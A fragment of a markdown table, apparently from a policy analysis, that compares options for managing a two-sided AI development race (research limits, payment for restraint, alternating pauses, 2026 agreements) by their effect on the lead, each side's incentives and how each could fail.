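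| Limit on automated AI research | Grows more slowly | It can keep competing and stay ahead | A sudden decisive lead becomes less likely | Inspectors cannot tell permitted work from banned work |
| Payment for restraint | Roughly stays, but chips or data centres would narrow it | It keeps most of its lead at a price | It gets access or income that it lacks | Either side stops paying once it has what it wants |
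| Alternating short pauses | Returns to about 20 points after each cycle | A betrayal costs little, and the loss is mostly temporary | It accepts no permanent limit | One side misses a turn, or cannot prove that it stopped |
| Agreements of 2026 | No effect | They cost it nothing in the race | They cost it nothing in the race | Undefined thresholds and no verification |
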